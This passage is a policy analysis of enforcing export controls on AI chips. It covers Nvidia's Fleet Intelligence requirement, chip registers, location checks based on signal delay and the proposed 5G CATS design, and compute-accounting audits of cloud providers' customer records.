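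It is less clear whether Nvidia's staff can look at a named customer's machines. Nvidia says that it gathers anonymous signals about faults across all enrolled chips to predict failures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report from early November, adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Even when Nvidia hosts the data, its permission to examine it depends on the contract.

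BIS has no documented access of its own. An operator can download its inventory as a spreadsheet file and give it to an auditor, but anyone can edit a spreadsheet. The auditor would do better to watch the operator log in and start a new identity check, then compare the result with the chips in the room. Nvidia says the agent can also provide its data directly from the server in common formats, so an auditor with the operator's cooperation could in principle collect it there without going through Nvidia's cloud.

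### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia announced the service as opt-in software that customers install to keep their chips healthy. It also said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This assurance mattered in China, where officials suspected hidden access. Reuters reported around the same time that the software could help locate chips, partly by timing their replies. Nvidia had shown this ability only in confidential demonstrations, and Tom's Hardware noted that the company had not formally confirmed it. TechInformed, also drawing on Reuters, wrote that the location feature would come first to Blackwell, then the newest generation of chips, and that Nvidia was exploring options for older hardware.

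Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available on May 11, 2026, after early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, had given feedback. Its announcement was still about temperature, power and failing parts.

By early November, Nvidia had begun requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enroll in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners, according to people cited in the Bloomberg report. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so providers had a reason to accept. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would need to enroll to keep their status.

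The statement of November 30 went further. Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-US neoclouds and described it as a tool with which customers could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It said it would also go on checking customers' sites after delivery. Several details that would matter to an operator remained open:

- *The deadline.* TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no timetable.
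- *The penalty.* Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.
- *The method of checking location.* Nvidia promised verification of location without explaining how it would work in an audit, as TecnoAndroid also notes.
- *The companies and chips covered.* "Neocloud" has no legal definition. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* refers to "some" overseas providers. It is also unclear whether a provider must enroll every chip it already owns or only new ones.
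- *What reaches the Commerce Department.* The wording has customers proving things to auditors. Nvidia announced no stream of data to BIS, and no duty on itself to report chips that fail a check or go silent.

Nvidia, a private company, sets this requirement for its customers, and BIS has not made it law. Nvidia could waive it for a valuable buyer or drop it when political pressure eases. But a supplier can impose such a condition quickly and worldwide, without waiting for Congress or a foreign government.

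### What Nvidia could do to a company that refuses

The obvious penalty for a neocloud that refuses to enroll is for Nvidia to stop selling to it. Nvidia has done something similar before. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

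Losing Nvidia's supply would severely hurt a growing cloud company. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and burden customers who had already passed background checks. Nvidia's announcement doesn't promise that enrollment will make approval easier, and only BIS could grant a license.

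The threat has much less force against someone who never buys from Nvidia directly. Huang told the senators that chips had reached China from "our customers' customers' customer". Such a smuggler needs a reseller who will take the order, and can set up another shell company if Nvidia blocks the first. The threat may also have weakened in the region that worries US officials most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the November rule. While shipments are stopped, an operator there who refuses risks only the chance of future deliveries.

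In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang called Fleet Intelligence a technology to help detect and prevent smuggling. He also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and committed Nvidia to sharing information with the government. This was a change of tone from his earlier statement that Nvidia "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion", reported in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition, told CBS News that chips could have been diverted despite Nvidia's tracking if Megaspeed had sophisticated enough ways around it.

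About a month before the hearing, Huang said of Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia had "counted every one". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this, saying that some of the chips were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the same hearing that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. Huang's statement about the count and Warren's claim could both be partly true, because a count covers only the day of the visit. A daily identity check would have recorded the date each chip stopped reporting, but Nvidia did not announce Fleet Intelligence until six months after it had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

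### How many chips the service covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the number is growing. It did not say how many chips are installed worldwide.

Nvidia says that DGX Cloud, its own cloud service, runs on "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, so at least 200,000. Warren said at the hearing that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. Together these come to about 1.2 million, and 100,000 is around 8 percent of that. The true share must be much smaller, because the total leaves out nearly every other buyer in the world, including the largest American cloud companies. Warren is a critic of Nvidia and her figure may be imprecise, but this conclusion would fail only if her figure were far too high.

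The number of chips the service monitors is also close to estimates of the scale of diversion. CNAS estimated that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, more than twice the figure in earlier press accounts. At the Earthmade price of roughly $35,000 per chip, that would be about 130,000 chips, so this one suspected company may have bought as many chips as the entire service now monitors.

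The enrolled chips are unlikely to be the suspicious ones, since their owners mostly volunteered. The new requirement should bring in less cooperative owners, but it still leaves gaps, as the earlier cases show. Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, would have had to enroll. Earthmade was a small American company. The buyer in the Super Micro case, known only as Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use, so it might not have counted as a cloud provider.

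Fleet Intelligence also provides weaker evidence for older chips. It can monitor the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For a Hopper chip, such as an H100 or H200, an auditor gets the serial number that the software reports, without signed evidence. Hopper has some attestation features, but TechInformed describes Blackwell's as stronger, which may be why Nvidia began there. All 27 servers in the Earthmade order held H100s. C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of smuggled or suspect GPUs through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, and every model it named predates Blackwell. The service is therefore best suited to catching future diversion. For many of the chips that have already disappeared, it would offer only weak evidence even if someone enrolled them.

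Nobody diverting chips has a reason to enroll them. Buyers in China can run an Nvidia chip without the Fleet Intelligence agent, as everybody did before December 2025.

### When silence means something

A smuggled chip that never reports to Nvidia looks the same as a lawful chip whose owner never installed the agent. A missing report is suspicious only if someone has a list of the chips that should report.

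Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the lawful owners. Suppose, as before, that *S* controlled chips exist abroad and that smugglers have taken *N* of them. Let *r* be the share of lawful chips that report as they should, and assume that smuggled chips never report. The probability that a silent chip is a smuggled one is then

*P* = *N* / (*N* + (*S* − *N*)(1 − *r*))

With a million chips abroad and 10,000 of them smuggled, the results are as follows.

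| Share of lawful chips that report | Lawful chips that stay silent | Chance that a silent chip is smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 891,000 | 1.1 percent |
| 90 percent | 99,000 | 9.2 percent |
| 99 percent | 9,900 | 50 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 990 | 91 percent |

When only 10 percent of lawful chips report, the chance that a silent chip was smuggled is barely above the 1 percent rate for all chips. When 99 percent do, silence is a strong clue that a chip was smuggled, but BIS would still have about 20,000 silent chips to explain, more than ten times the number of end-use checks it carries out in a year.

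Chips may stop reporting for many legitimate reasons. An operator may switch them off, send them for repair, keep them in storage or block the agent with a badly configured firewall. An agency could reduce false alarms by waiting several weeks before acting, but this would also give smugglers more time. It could also look for patterns, since scattered failures across a data center suggest ordinary faults, while the loss of contact with 2,400 chips at one site in the same week suggests that someone has moved them.

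Fleet Intelligence could help here even without a complete list, because it has a record of each enrolled chip and can detect when one stops reporting. If the smuggler in the Malaysian case that CNAS described had needed to enroll the 2,400 chips before shipping them on to China, the service's records would have shown within days that they had stopped reporting. Someone would still have had to check those records, and Nvidia has not said that anyone will.

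### Who would keep a chip register

The register that CNAS and, later, Avellar and Grunewald recommended would supply the missing list. It would need to record at least each chip's identity, current owner, the site where it should be and whether it is in use.

BIS is the natural choice to keep the register if the register is meant to support penalties, because it can legally demand information from exporters and already receives their shipping records. The main argument against choosing BIS is that its data systems are weak, and a register of several million chips would change every day.

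Nvidia could start much sooner. It knows the serial numbers it has issued and the first buyer of each product, and it holds certificates for its devices. Nvidia's documentation for its networking products describes Device Identity Services, a public website that provides the certificates used in attestation. An auditor could use a similar source for GPUs to confirm that a device exists and is genuine, but not to find its owner or site. A register at Nvidia would also omit other manufacturers' chips, and it would make a company that profits from sales responsible for reporting that some of its chips had been diverted. An independent body with access to records from both the companies and BIS would avoid that conflict of interest, although somebody would have to pay for it and persuade rival companies to trust it with their customer lists.

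Importing countries could keep registers too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is not yet a register of individual chips, but if American records showed 50,000 chips going to Malaysia and its data centers reported 30,000, both governments would know that 20,000 were unaccounted for.

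The register's accuracy would depend on what happened after the first sale, no matter who kept it. The next table lists the entries a usable register would seem to need and how a smuggler might abuse each one.

| Event | What the register would need | How a smuggler might abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Serial number, device certificate, buyer, intended site | Buy through a shell company |
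| Installation | A signed answer from the chip and a check of the site | Relay answers from another location |
| Resale | Confirmation from seller and buyer, then a new check | Sell to a company that soon disappears |
| Repair | A link between old and new identifiers, and the return of the faulty part | Report a working chip as faulty and keep it |
| Storage | A reason, a place and an expected end date | Fill the boxes with dummies |
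| Scrapping | Proof of destruction, or return to the manufacturer | Record working chips as scrap |

Resale is probably the hardest to record. Nvidia's contracts could require buyers to report resales, but a third or fourth buyer may have no contract with Nvidia. A more practical rule would keep the chip in the last reported owner's name until a new owner enrolled it. Sellers would then have a reason to finish the paperwork, because they would be the ones questioned if the chip went missing.

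Repairs can change which serial number is paired with which key, because a printed serial number usually refers to a board, while the secret key is in the chip. If a workshop moves a chip to a new board, an auditor could find a known key paired with an unfamiliar serial number. Without a record of the repair, this would look like fraud. Nvidia already collects serial numbers to track chips through warranty returns, so it must have part of the repair history for chips it handles itself. It would not have the history for repairs at an independent workshop, and certainly not at one in China.

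### Standards for tracing chips

A register that covered several manufacturers would need common formats, and existing standards supply only some of them. Attestation standards are the furthest along. Nvidia's networking documentation refers to the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, a format from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Manufacturers can use it to publish the expected values that a verifier compares with a chip's measurements. With such a common format, one auditor's software could in principle check chips from different companies.

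Work on tracing a chip's history is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, hosted presentations listed as *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026). Speakers from Google and Microsoft argued that cloud providers must verify that the hardware they receive is authentic, but cannot do this alone. An IBM speaker described how data collected during manufacturing can reveal malicious tampering without destroying the chip. Other speakers from Microsoft and HP discussed supply chain visibility and the security of a device over its lifetime.

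These companies mainly want to know whether a chip is safe to install, while BIS wants to know where it went afterwards. Both need a reliable way to confirm that the chip delivered is the one that left the factory. After that, a cloud company may demand a full history from its suppliers but still object to telling a regulator, or Nvidia, each time it moves or sells a server. A standard for export enforcement would need a common way to record changes of owner, site and status, which buyers have the least commercial reason to share.

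## Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

A register can list the site where a chip should be, and a signed reply can confirm which chip sent it. An auditor also needs evidence of where the chip is, preferably without relying on the owner's claims. Delay-based location verification estimates the chip's location from signal travel time. A landmark server sends the chip a random number to sign and records how long the exchange takes.

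### Why a fast reply proves more than a slow one

The limit on distance follows from the speed of light. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance *d* between the landmark and the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

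Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply after 5 milliseconds. Light travels 200 km per millisecond in fiber, so the chip is within 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km. An auditor who does not want to assume the signal stayed in fiber can use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which gives 750 km. Even the larger circle excludes southern China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through fiber.

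The 500 km circle also contains Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. The reply therefore rules out China, but the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. If an export license specifies one building in Johor, the auditor needs to use a closer landmark or visit the site.

The chip is usually much nearer than the limit because cables bend, routers queue messages, and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit in fiber. These delays make the circle larger, but the chip is always inside it.

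A slow reply is much less informative. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds over fiber, the chip is within 4,000 km of Singapore, a range that includes both Shenzhen and Shanghai. The chip could be in either city, or in Singapore on a congested line. An operator can always delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence".

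This makes the method better at clearing chips of suspicion than at finding them. CNAS (2025) recommended it for that purpose, as software that an owner could use to prove that a chip is not in China. An honest owner then has a reason to give the chip a good connection, because a fast reply ends the inquiry.

Slow replies can still serve as a warning. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), a chip is worth investigating if the area where it could be suddenly grows to cover half the globe. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne suggest comparing each chip's reply time with its own past reply times. If a chip's replies took 5 milliseconds for months and now take 30, someone may have moved it. They acknowledge that the data center may have changed internet provider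 instead, so the slowdown is only a reason to inquire.

### From one circle to a location

Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. An unsigned outline with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with network researchers and describes how a working system might find that area.

1. Landmarks time signals to one another. Because they know the real distances between them, they learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
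2. The chip proves its identity to one landmark, which passes the chip's network address to others near the claimed site.
3. Each landmark takes a series of readings, typically 20, and keeps the shortest, which contains the least waiting time.
4. The landmarks convert their shortest readings into distances and combine them.
5. The system repeats the check over hours or days and flags a chip only if the readings are consistently suspicious.

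The calibration in the first step narrows the circles, because signals on real networks cover less ground per millisecond than light in a straight fiber, but it also makes the circles less certain to contain the chip. The outline sets the distance limit so that about 5 percent of calibration readings fall outside it. A lawful chip with an unusually fast line could therefore seem closer to a landmark than it is, which would put its true site outside the circle. Repeating the check would not remove this error, because the line would still be unusually fast. An auditor could avoid it by using calibrated distances to choose which chips to question, then using limits based on the speed of light before accusing anybody.

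Brass and Aarne compare delay with two more familiar ways of locating a device.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | About 3 to 100 meters | Signals are easy to fake and may not reach the inside of a data center |
| Mobile networks and other radio beacons | About 50 to 500 meters in most cities | Public infrastructure is insecure, and the chip would typically need an antenna |
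| Signal delay | About 10 to 1,000 km | Landmarks must be secure, numerous and well placed |

They prefer the least precise method because it is the hardest to falsify. The precision an auditor needs depends on the distance to the nearest border. From Singapore, any reply in under 13 milliseconds rules out China. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the mainland opposite, or 1.3 if the auditor assumes the signal travels through fiber. Few data centers would reply that quickly unless the landmark was very close. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore calls for dense landmarks near such borders, perhaps supplemented by authenticated satellite signals.

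The same outline cites research that located machines to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. Those studies covered ordinary computers on well-connected networks. The outline says providers in less developed regions may route domestic traffic through other countries, which would lengthen the delays. The five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk are all outside Europe and the United States. Accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing, according to the outline.

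The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, assessed location checks in *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026). According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the paper rates pairing delay-based checks with physical inspection as the most feasible of the suggested combinations. This pairing is practical because a timing check costs almost nothing to repeat, so it can run daily on every connected chip and leave inspectors free to visit the sites where chips fail it.

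### What the calculation takes for granted

The distance limit follows from physics, but an auditor must also assume that the right chip sent the reply, that the landmark is where the records place it, and that the recorded time is genuine. A capable adversary can interfere with timings and landmarks. Brass and Aarne think moderately and highly advanced opponents could still manipulate delay-based checks, though they expect most less advanced opponents not to try.

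The method also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and report up to 100 percent correct re-identification in small-scale tests. Alpay and Alpay also used hardware timing in place of a key, and separated two chips without error. However, the chips were different Nvidia products, and they concede that the result does not show that the method can separate two chips of the same model, which an auditor checking 50,000 identical B200s would need to do.

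In most proposals, the landmark times the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant chips that can enforce rules on their own use, includes a version in which the chip does the timing. The chip could then certify only that it is in an allowed area, without revealing even its approximate position. This would suit owners who worry about surveillance, but the chip must be sure that it is communicating with a genuine landmark. Scott Best, a security specialist at the chip company Rambus, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that such measurements are reliable only if the network traffic is sufficiently authenticated.

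Only a connected chip can reply to a timing check, so even a perfect check could not have helped the official who found unopened Nvidia boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian site.

### Measurements on rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay published actual distances for data-center GPUs. They rented the machines like ordinary customers and measured reply times with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices around the world.

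For a machine with a B200, 169 devices responded. One reported a time that was impossible for its registered position, so Alpay and Alpay discarded it. Using the other 168, they placed the machine within 44 km of the data center the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula puts the machine at most 79 km away. For a machine with an older V100, the nearest useful device was farther away, so they could place the machine only within 270 km, but they still ruled out all 11 false locations.

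In another run, having few landmarks left the machine's location uncertain. Signal delay was measured from a rented machine in Sofia to 48 landmarks, of which 30 responded, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test rejected cities such as New York and Singapore but accepted Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from the true site. Determining the location required other network information.

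These results suggest that landmark placement matters more than any refinement to the mathematics. They can't be used as an error rate for export enforcement because nobody was trying to deceive the test, the sample was a handful of machines, and the measurements timed the server's network connection rather than a signed reply from the GPU. A signed reply takes longer because the GPU has to produce the signature and another processor has to pass it on. The owner of the discarded device had registered it in the wrong place, and other public landmarks may have the same error.

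### The H100 prototype

Supporters of location checks often mention that the method already works on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald write that "a rudimentary version" has been successfully prototyped on these chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, refers to "working prototypes" in the plural and says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km).

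None of the three names the builder or gives the number of chips, the sites, the distances to the landmarks, the error or the number of failed attempts. The page gives the 50-mile figure for the method in general and does not tie it to a measurement on an H100.

If the accounts are right, the prototype shows that an H100 can answer a landmark with proof of its identity and that rented servers can act as landmarks, so a pilot would not need special buildings or equipment. But a test with one chip and one nearby server would also qualify as a prototype. Without the missing figures, an outside engineer cannot repeat the reported test, and BIS cannot estimate how many lawful chips would fail it.

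According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025), Nvidia's own location feature relies on signal delays to servers that the company runs. The feature is no better documented, since neither the private demonstrations in 2025 nor the promise of November 2026 came with published accuracy figures.

### Authorization over a private 5G network

Reply times vary over ordinary internet connections, even for lawful chips. The verifier therefore has to accept the slowest reply that a lawful chip is likely to send, and every millisecond of tolerance lets a diverted chip be about 100 km farther away without being detected. 5G CATS, a November 2026 proposal by Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University, aims to reduce that tolerance by sending the reply over a route that avoids the internet and the owner's server.

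One design puts a 5G radio, an encryption unit and a switch that can halt computation into the same package as the GPU. Each approved site has its own small 5G cell, which a licensed carrier operates so that the chip's owner does not control it. A regulator or its agent sends a challenge through the cell at a random moment. If the chip answers correctly and in time, it receives a short "lease" to continue computing. If it doesn't, it stops when the lease runs out and starts again after the next successful check.

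Rajaraman and colleagues designed this system and simulated its radio timing, but nobody has built it. They ran 1,000 checks in each of 20 simulated versions of a cell, and compared ordinary 5G with a low-latency service that carriers can configure for industrial customers.

| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
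| Slowest reply the verifier accepts | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Tolerance between the two | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Extra distance that could fit in the tolerance | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Distance from which every relayed reply fails | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The fifth row uses the same formula, with the tolerance in place of the whole round trip. The last row comes from simulating a relay, in which someone forwards messages between an approved cell and a chip elsewhere. The proposed system rejected 1 percent of replies relayed over 50 km, 27 percent over 150 km and 99 percent over 250 km. That would be ample for a cell in Singapore but less reliable for one in northern Vietnam, which is much closer to China.

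In the simulation, permanently disabling a chip after one late reply would have locked 11 of the 20 honest chips, because the cutoff deliberately rejects one honest reply in 1,000. Under the proposed rule, the verifier flags a chip only after nine or more failures in its last 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that, if honest failures are independent, this happens by chance about once in a million such periods. For a million chips, that is about one false alarm each time the whole fleet is checked 1,000 times. Applied to the simulated timings, the rule flagged none of the honest chips and every chip relayed from 100 km or more. But failures may well cluster in practice, such as when a radio develops a fault, and Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that 20 simulated runs cannot establish a real false-alarm rate.

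Other parts have been described but not built. The simulation had one chip per cell, 300 meters from the antenna with a clear line of sight and no competing traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips between metal racks. It left out the check that compares the chip's claimed cell with the carrier's records. The simulator also lacked two features of low-latency 5G that the design relies on, which probably made the simulated replies slower than a real system's. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore do not claim that a real cell would perform better or worse than their figures.

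Even if every part of the design worked, it could not locate chips already in use, because it requires a new chip package. It also does more than verify location, since the chip stops working if a message from an American regulator fails to arrive. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that the ability to shut chips down remotely could create new security vulnerabilities, whereas verifying their location adds little risk. A buyer in Malaysia might accept a daily distance check but refuse a chip that can be shut down this way.

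### What location checks would cost

Timing checks on existing chips look cheap. Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same IAPS report, put firmware development at less than $1 million and landmarks at another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the landmark range is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year.

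The lower estimate seems to be based on a much smaller network. At $25,000 a year each, $1 million pays for ten landmark servers for four years and leaves nothing for firmware. Ten landmarks might be enough to show that chips in a few hubs, such as Singapore and Johor, are not in China, but probably not enough for worldwide coverage. According to AI Frontiers, earlier research indicates that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy globally.

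Even the highest estimate is small compared with the price of the chips. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost $12.50 per chip per year, or about 0.04 percent of the $35,000 that an H100 cost in the Earthmade order. But the estimates cover the measuring equipment and the firmware, and leave out much of what an enforcement agency would have to pay for: a register of expected locations, technical help for owners whose firewalls block the landmarks, and above all people to follow up failed checks.

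The schedule is less certain than the price. IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months, according to Transformer, while skeptics note that major changes in chip design usually take two to three years. The disagreement is largely about whether new firmware is enough. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the necessary key is already in the chip, which favors the shorter estimate for recent chips. A design like 5G CATS would clearly need the longer schedule.

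### The objection about scale

In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, and called for a full review of technical feasibility first. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, trade groups said the technology should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The fund calls this a Catch-22 because the companies that oppose deployment cite the lack of deployment as evidence against it.

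Avellar and Grunewald offer a more substantial reply, that verification methods in general need only make evasion more expensive. This is a good answer to the complaint that clever smugglers would get through, though the added expense deters small smugglers more than large ones. If defeating the check at one site cost $5 million, to take an illustrative figure, a smuggler with 24 chips worth $840,000 would spend more on evasion than the chips are worth. For a smuggler with 2,400 chips, as in the Malaysian shell-company case, the same expense would be about 6 percent of the $84 million that the chips would cost at the Earthmade price. A smuggler who keeps the chips offline avoids the expense entirely, unless a register shows that the chips should be responding.

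Raising the smuggler's costs also does not help the owner of a lawful chip that fails the check. The trade groups have a point about false alarms, because neither the H100 prototype nor the tests on rented GPUs came close to measuring how often they occur. But a trial could put a limit on the rate without global deployment. If *n* lawful chips all pass, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of false alarms is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 30,000 chips without a false alarm would therefore put the rate below about one in 10,000, or 100 per million chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already covers more than three times as many chips as such a trial would need. The trial would have to spread its chips across many data centers, however, because chips in one building share a network connection and their results would be far from independent.

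Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a GPU in Singapore could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Measuring delay from more landmarks would not distinguish these cases. This is a reason to examine customer accounts as well, but only a weak reason to stop checking whether chips have left Singapore.

Measuring how many diverted chips go undetected would require a trial in which someone tries to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for one. Lucid, which develops verification technology, would build the system, and a government-funded institute would attack it under a test plan that Lucid could not review in advance. One requirement is that the system detect when GPUs are moved without authorization. Before testing began, the two sides would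 agree on how to publish the results, including failures.

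## Auditing compute use through cloud account records

A location check can show that a chip is in Johor, but not whether the company using it is allowed to. The provider that rents out the chip has better evidence because it bills a customer for its use. Avellar and Grunewald propose using those bills in a compute provisioning audit, which would work out how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. The calculation, called compute accounting, comes from Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help governments enforce rules on AI.

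### How the audit would work

Avellar and Grunewald divide the work into four steps.

1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, and links them to each customer's unique identifier. It adds readings such as utilization and power draw where it has them.
2. It calculates how much computing each customer used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.
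3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. A chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour.
4. Twice a year, it sends BIS or an accredited auditor a report that lists each customer's total, with the supporting records.

The provider carries out all four steps itself. Until someone else examines the logs, the audit is self-reporting, and the comparison in the third step shows only that the provider's records agree with one another.

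Reports every six months would also be slow. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, use a 60-day training run as their example of a very large AI project. A customer could start and finish such a run between two reports, so BIS would learn of it too late to stop it, though it might still be able to impose a penalty.

### Calculating a customer's total

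The formula is

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the customer's software actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use to train AI models. At 40 percent utilization, the total is

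989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The provider would bill 720,000 chip-hours for this. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, that comes to $3.6 million, so there should also be a payment for an auditor to trace.

Published examples provide a check on the formula. Heim and Egan calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. The formula gives a close result of 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching the same threshold would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. But at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 38,000 chips would be enough. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower version of the chip. BIS could compare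 providers' reports only if the providers used the same inputs.

The number of chips and the hours come from the bill and are fairly reliable. The peak speed depends on the exact model and the number format, since an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Utilization is the least certain input. If the provider cannot measure it, Avellar and Grunewald would let the provider use a default value or infer one from power consumption. But Heim and colleagues point out that power does not rise in proportion to performance. Monitoring software can also mislead, because it may report a chip as 100 percent busy when it is running at only a fraction of its peak speed.

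In the example, 20 percent utilization would give 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 60 percent would give 1.5 × 10²⁴. If the legal limit were 1.2 × 10²⁴, whether the auditor found a violation could depend entirely on the default utilization value. An auditor can avoid this problem for many customers by assuming 100 percent utilization, which gives the most compute the customer could have used (2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example). If that maximum is below the limit, the auditor can clear the account from the bill alone.

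A limit on capacity would be simpler to audit than a limit on work done. The November rule sets its threshold in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules, so auditors should learn more about compliance from an allocation log than from a utilization reading.

### Which records a customer can distort

Heim and colleagues examined which records cloud providers collect, using interviews and the privacy policies of companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and Lambda. They also considered how easily a customer could distort each kind of record.

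| Record | Use in an audit | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, network addresses | Identify the customer | Yes, much of it |
| Hardware requested and hours used | Calculate the most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Estimate the computing done and the type of job | Yes, but probably with a loss of efficiency |
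| Chip activity and memory traffic inside each server | Make the same estimates more precisely | Yes, with a similar loss |
| The customer's code and data | Establish exactly what the job was | Providers do not normally inspect it |

An auditor may therefore know to the hour how long 1,000 chips ran and still have the wrong name for the customer.

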